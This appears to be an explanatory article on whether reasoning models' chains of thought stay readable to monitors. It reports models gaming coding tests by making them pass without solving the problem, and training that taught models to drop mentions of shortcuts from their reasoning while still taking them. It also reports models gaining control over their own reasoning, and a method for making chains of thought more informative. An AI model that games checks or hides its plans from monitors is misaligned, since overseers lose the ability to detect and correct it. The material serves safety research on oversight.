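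Better text prediction, like architecture, seems to reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. The same study found that models with lower perplexity after initial training, meaning that they predict text better, were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. If this link holds, the written steps will become less necessary even if no developer uses loops, because initial training optimizes text prediction.

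### Training pressure on the text

Reasoning models learn mainly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If the reward depends only on the result, this should in principle keep the chain of thought informative, because training favours text that helps the model succeed and doesn't directly penalise embarrassing statements. OpenAI's 2025 results are consistent with this. Monitorability rose early in two of its large training runs and didn't fall much afterwards, although two runs are limited evidence.

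In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The plan to cheat often appeared explicitly in its chain of thought. When the researchers changed the reward to penalize stating the plan, the model learned to leave it out and continued to cheat.

Google later reported an accidental version of this experiment. The safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking improper shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention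 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number that went unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. The number mentioned would have fallen, so anyone who tracked only the model's words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer.

Google also did a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the text very likely caused the decline. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the result shows that the model had described its shortcuts out of habit and didn't need the descriptions to take them, so training could remove the descriptions while the shortcuts continued.

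OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

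Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. Pachocki notes that reasoning models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the text they leave alone.

The growth in Astra's control over its chain of thought is still unexplained. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from earlier in 2026, tested 13 models and found that none followed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning seemed to reduce this ability, which fell by more than a factor of ten during training in one small open model, but in Astra it rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't grade Astra's reasoning directly to any significant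 extent. Cheng reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro also has this ability, with stronger control than any model current in October 2026.

Training might also be able to make the text more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a chain of thought according to how much it reveals about the model's own output. The quantity is called mutual information:

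information = (uncertainty about the output before reading the text) − (uncertainty after reading it)

The method doesn't need a monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

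Text can predict an output without explaining it. A chain of thought that consisted only of "I will answer fish" would remove nearly all uncertainty about the answer but reveal nothing about the hint that led to it. The measured gains suggest that models don't simply do this, but the reward doesn't distinguish text that states an answer from text that helped produce it.
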